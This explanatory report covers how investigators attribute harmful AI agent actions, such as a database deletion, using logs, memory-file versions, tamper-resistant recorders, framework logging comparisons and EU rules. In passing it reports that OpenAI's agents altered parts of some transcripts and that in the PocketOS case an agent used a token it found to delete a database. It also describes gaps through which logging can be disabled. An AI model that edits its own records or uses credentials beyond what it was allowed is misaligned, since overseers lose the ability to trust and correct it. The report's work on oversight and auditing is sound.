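An investigator would first check who or what executed the command. The database server's log should show the deletion at 15:12:15 under the agent's key, and the vendor's log should show that request req_7Kd2 returned this command. If both logs match this entry, the agent very probably ran the command, because an employee who had typed it and forged the entry couldn't have put a matching reply in the vendor's log.

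The next step is to find out who decided on the deletion. The employee asked only for a repair. The subagent's transcript might contain a "user" message with instructions to delete, but the parent field shows that the main agent wrote the subagent's task.

The memory file leads to a different conclusion. Version 31 contains the line "if the update fails, delete the database and start again", which is missing from version 30. The line is also in the stored context, so it reached the model. The agent might have made the edit by running a shell command under the employee's login, so the investigator checks the tool calls around 14:30. If none touched the file, someone using the employee's login very probably wrote the line by hand. The employee may have deleted it at 4:00, but that would have created version 32 and left version 31 unchanged.

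The approval makes this a directed action even without the memory file, but the employee may have given it out of habit. An order written 42 minutes earlier is much better evidence that the employee wanted the database deleted, as long as nobody else was using the laptop. If the order had instead been in a web page that the agent read, the context field would have been evidence that an outsider gave it. If no order appeared in the context, the investigator could conclude that the agent had proposed the deletion itself.

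### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An agent or employee who can edit the record can remove evidence, and OpenAI's agents altered parts of some transcripts. The program that writes the record should run under a separate system account that neither the agent nor the employee controls. Requests to the model and tools should pass through this program so that it doesn't rely on the agent to report them.

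The recorder should write an entry before each command runs and another when the result arrives. If it sends the first entry to a separate log server in time, a copy will survive even if the command wipes the laptop's disk. Before running a destructive command, the framework could wait for the log server to confirm that it has the entry. The agent would then be unable to delete databases while the log server was down. Many companies would accept that, but few would want an outage to stop the agent from reading files.

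A copy of the log should go to someone with no stake in the outcome. If the main risk is an employee altering the log, the company's security department can hold the copy. If the employee and employer are on opposite sides of a dispute, an outside service should hold at least the latest hash of a hash chain, so that the employer can't rewrite the log undetected either. Numbering records consecutively would also reveal missing entries.

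Even a log that goes to a separate server can have gaps if the settings are wrong. Administrators can lock the address that Claude Code sends its logs to, but before version 2.1.217 a developer could still redirect some of the data. According to Anthropic, a developer can still turn off the export unless the administrator also locks a separate setting. A settings file in a downloaded project can turn it off too, unless a higher-priority setting overrides it, so an outsider might be able to stop the logging by getting a developer to open a project.

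The company also has to decide how long to keep the records. Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, so the record of the employee's March request for a weekly deletion would be gone by the time the task removed the wrong database in May. The retention period for a standing instruction or scheduled task should start when that instruction or task stops having any effect. Six months would be a reasonable minimum, since victims may take weeks to notice the harm and longer to bring a claim.

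### How much storage a busy agent needs

Suppose a busy agent handles 200 requests a day. At the average of 10.8 tool calls per request that Zhu and colleagues found, it makes 2,160 tool calls. Assume one model call for each tool call, plus one for the final reply to each request, which makes 2,360 model calls. If each sends 100,000 tokens of context, at about four bytes per token, the framework sends 400 kB per call:

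2,360 × 400 kB ≈ 0.94 GB a day, or about 170 GB over 180 days

Most of that is repetition, because each call resends the earlier conversation. The recorder could store each piece of text once and list the pieces that made up each call. If a typical call adds 8 kB of new text and each tool call needs another 3 kB for the other fields, the total falls to about 25 MB a day, or 4.6 GB over 180 days.

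Storing even the larger amount would cost about $4 a month at 2.3 cents per gigabyte, a typical price for cloud storage. Services that index and search logs usually charge much more per gigabyte, so a company could send them only the short fields, about 6.5 MB a day, and keep the full text in ordinary storage.

Limits on entry size may be a bigger problem than cost. When Claude Code includes the full request in its exported log, it cuts the text at 60 kB by default. That would preserve only 15% of a 400 kB context, and the missing part might contain the order to delete the database. Claude Code can write the complete text to separate files instead, but the company then has to collect those files.

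### What four frameworks record now

The table compares OpenClaw, Claude Code, Codex and GitHub's Copilot coding agent, which runs on GitHub's servers. "Optional" means someone has to turn the feature on.

| Field | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex | GitHub's coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the trigger | Sender's account on some channels; history of scheduled runs | Signed-in account on exported events | How the session started | Person who started the task |
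| Link to parent agent | Usually | Optional, in beta | Unclear | Subagent's work appears in the session log |
| Text sent to the model | Not kept in full by default | Optional, without the model's reasoning | User's prompts, optional in exports | Optional, up to 1 MB per item, in preview |
| Model and request number | Model | Both | Model | GitHub's own request number |
| File versions and who changed them | Old settings; the agent's own memory edits | Optional hash of company-managed settings | Permission settings at the start of a session | Unclear |
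| Tool calls and results | Yes | Yes, but exports omit commands by default | Yes | Yes |
| Credential | Unclear | Signed-in account | Login method | Agent's identity and the person's |
| Approval | Command shown, with an approval number | Answer and its source | Answer and its source | Unclear |
| Time | Timestamps | Timestamps | Timestamps | Timestamps |
| Copy elsewhere | Optional | Optional | Optional | Yes, at GitHub |
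| Default retention | 24 hours for runtime logs | 30 days for transcripts | Unclear | 180 days in the audit log |

The OpenClaw column mostly describes the February 2026 version that Gruber and Hilgert tested. OpenClaw can now send structured records to another server through a plugin, according to its *OpenTelemetry export*. Its current documentation also mentions an audit ledger. A newer installation may therefore hold evidence that the researchers didn't find.

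Claude Code records where each approval came from, but the labels are easy to misread. The label "config" can mean company policy, the developer's own rules, an approval from earlier in the session, or a tool that never needs permission, and it doesn't show which applied. In sessions without an interactive window, Claude Code labels a command as approved by the user whenever it matches a rule the user once saved, so an investigator could mistake a month-old rule for a new decision.

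*Codex CLI Observability with OpenTelemetry* (Vaughan, 2026) lists a field for how each Codex session started and another that records whether a tool call was approved or denied, and where that decision came from. The source is important because the approver may also be a model. OpenAI uses a mode in which a second agent reviews some requests and approves those it considers low-risk, or high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorised.

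Codex doesn't export telemetry unless someone configures it to, according to *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry* (Vaughan, 2026). As of April 2026, it also exported nothing when another program used it as a tool through MCP, a standard interface. That gap could hide the fact that one agent was instructing another.

GitHub keeps the most evidence outside the operator's control. Its *Audit log events for agents* describes a field that marks the actor as an agent, another that names the person who initiated the event, and a third that links to the session. The Copilot coding agent's commits link to their session logs (GitHub, *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, 2026), which include the work of subagents (GitHub, *More visibility into Copilot coding agent sessions*, 2026). Users can archive cloud sessions but can't delete them (GitHub, *Managing agent sessions*).

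The commits list the agent as author and the person who started the task as co-author, whether that person typed one sentence or wrote half the code. The co-author line is therefore evidence of who started the task, but not of who wrote the code.

These protections are weaker for Copilot sessions on a person's own computer, because users can delete those sessions. Cantina's *Who was the agent acting on behalf of* notes that GitHub's audit log omits the prompts people send to Copilot locally. Since July 2026, some business customers have been able to stream these prompts, along with responses and tool calls, to a server of their choice. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) says they can also download this data on request, but only for the last 48 hours.

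The account fields in these logs mostly identify who signed in to the agent. In the PocketOS case, the agent found a token in a file and used it, so a record of the signed-in account wouldn't have shown which credential the agent used to delete the database. Claude Code's timestamps also don't include an estimate of clock error.

Developers can also remove records that a framework used to keep. Gruber and Hilgert cite an earlier forensic study that recovered no structured records of tool calls from AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for groups of agents. AutoGen's developers had deprecated its runtime logging.

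### OpenTelemetry's common format

An investigator who needs records from several frameworks has to work out which fields correspond. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for reporting what programs are doing, is developing common names for these fields. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the model requested, the model that replied and the reply's identifier.

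A log can follow the conventions and still be of little use for attribution. The only fields they require for every agent run are the type of operation and the model provider, and the provider's name may be wrong if requests pass through an intermediary. The standing instructions and messages are optional. None of the required or recommended fields identifies who or what triggered the run.

TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* found no field in the spec for recording a person's approval or linking it to the action it authorised. A framework could add its own fields for these, but another company's software might not recognise them.

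The format may also change. OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to a separate project in June 2026 and still classes them as "Development". They had no official release as of 21 August, according to Wang (2026) in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*. Investigators should record which version a log follows.

### The EU's logging rules

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation using it to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period.

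These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of products under EU safety law, such as lifts and toys.

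Whether the rules apply to an agent depends mainly on its intended purpose, not on how much damage it could do. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, while a general coding agent on an employee's laptop normally wouldn't, even if it could delete all the company's customer records.

The Act also doesn't specify most of what the logs must contain. Its only detailed list of required contents applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, and includes the time of each use and the people who checked the results. Other high-risk systems could probably comply with Article 12 without recording who changed a memory file or which message started a run.

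### Privacy, stored secrets and cost

A complete record of an agent's work can reveal private information about its operator, because employees may discuss their health with an agent, complain about a manager or paste in a private email. The record would also let an employer monitor staff closely while claiming to monitor only software.

Separating the short fields from the full text would reduce this risk. An investigator could find the deletion in the short fields, then open only that session's text with a second person's approval. The employee should be able to see who opened it. A hash in the main log doesn't completely hide a short message, though, because someone can hash likely guesses until one matches. Anthropic gives this as its reason for exporting hashes of company settings only when an administrator asks for them. Combining the text with a secret value before hashing it would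 prevent anyone without that value from guessing the text this way.

Logs can also collect passwords, so a store holding every agent's commands would be an attractive target for thieves. Claude Code leaves commands and file contents out of its exported logs by default, and Anthropic warns that commands may contain sensitive values. OpenClaw advises operators to turn on the capture of prompts and tool data only if the receiving server and retention period have been approved for that data.

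The recorder can replace each known secret with a fingerprint computed with a key that only the recorder holds. In the PocketOS case, the same fingerprint would have appeared when the agent read the token and when it used the token to delete the database. That would have been strong evidence of how the agent got access, without exposing a working token. Filters will miss some secrets, so the company still needs to encrypt the full text and replace any credential that leaks.

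Storage is cheap, as the estimate for a busy agent shows, but managing the records is expensive because someone has to configure the recorder, protect the keys, answer requests to open private text and check that entries are still arriving. A small company could reasonably keep full records only for agents that can delete data, spend money or send messages to outsiders.

### Modified software and orders given elsewhere

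An operator who runs open-source software can remove the recorder or write false entries, so better logging won't stop someone who plans to use an agent for crime. Victims will still depend on their own records and the vendor's. Inside a company, however, the database server can refuse an agent's commands unless the recorder confirms it has logged them, and remote attestation can make the recorder harder to replace.

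Logging by default would also make a missing log stronger evidence that the operator ordered the harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70% of innocent operators have no usable log today because export is optional, and that 90% of operators who ordered the harm have none. A missing log then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3 in favour of an order. If logging became standard and those figures fell to 2% and 60%, the ratio would be 30. An investigator should still find out why the log is missing, because an innocent operator whose disk failed would look guilty.

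People can also give instructions that no framework will record. A manager might tell the employee in a corridor to get rid of the database. That order can reach the agent only if someone types it, puts it in a file or gives it to the agent in some other form, so a complete record would still show whether the employee passed it on. It wouldn't show that the order came from the manager, which the company would have to establish from witnesses or other messages.

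An operator can also get a harmful result without explicitly ordering it. Suppose the employee had tried the same repair 100 times on a test copy and seen the agent delete the database in 30 of those attempts. The employee could then ask for "a repair" on the live system and wait. The record would contain an innocent request followed by a deletion that the agent proposed. If nobody had to approve the deletion, an investigator would probably conclude that the agent had initiated it. The investigator could use records of the earlier attempts to infer what the employee expected, but only if the test machine kept them.
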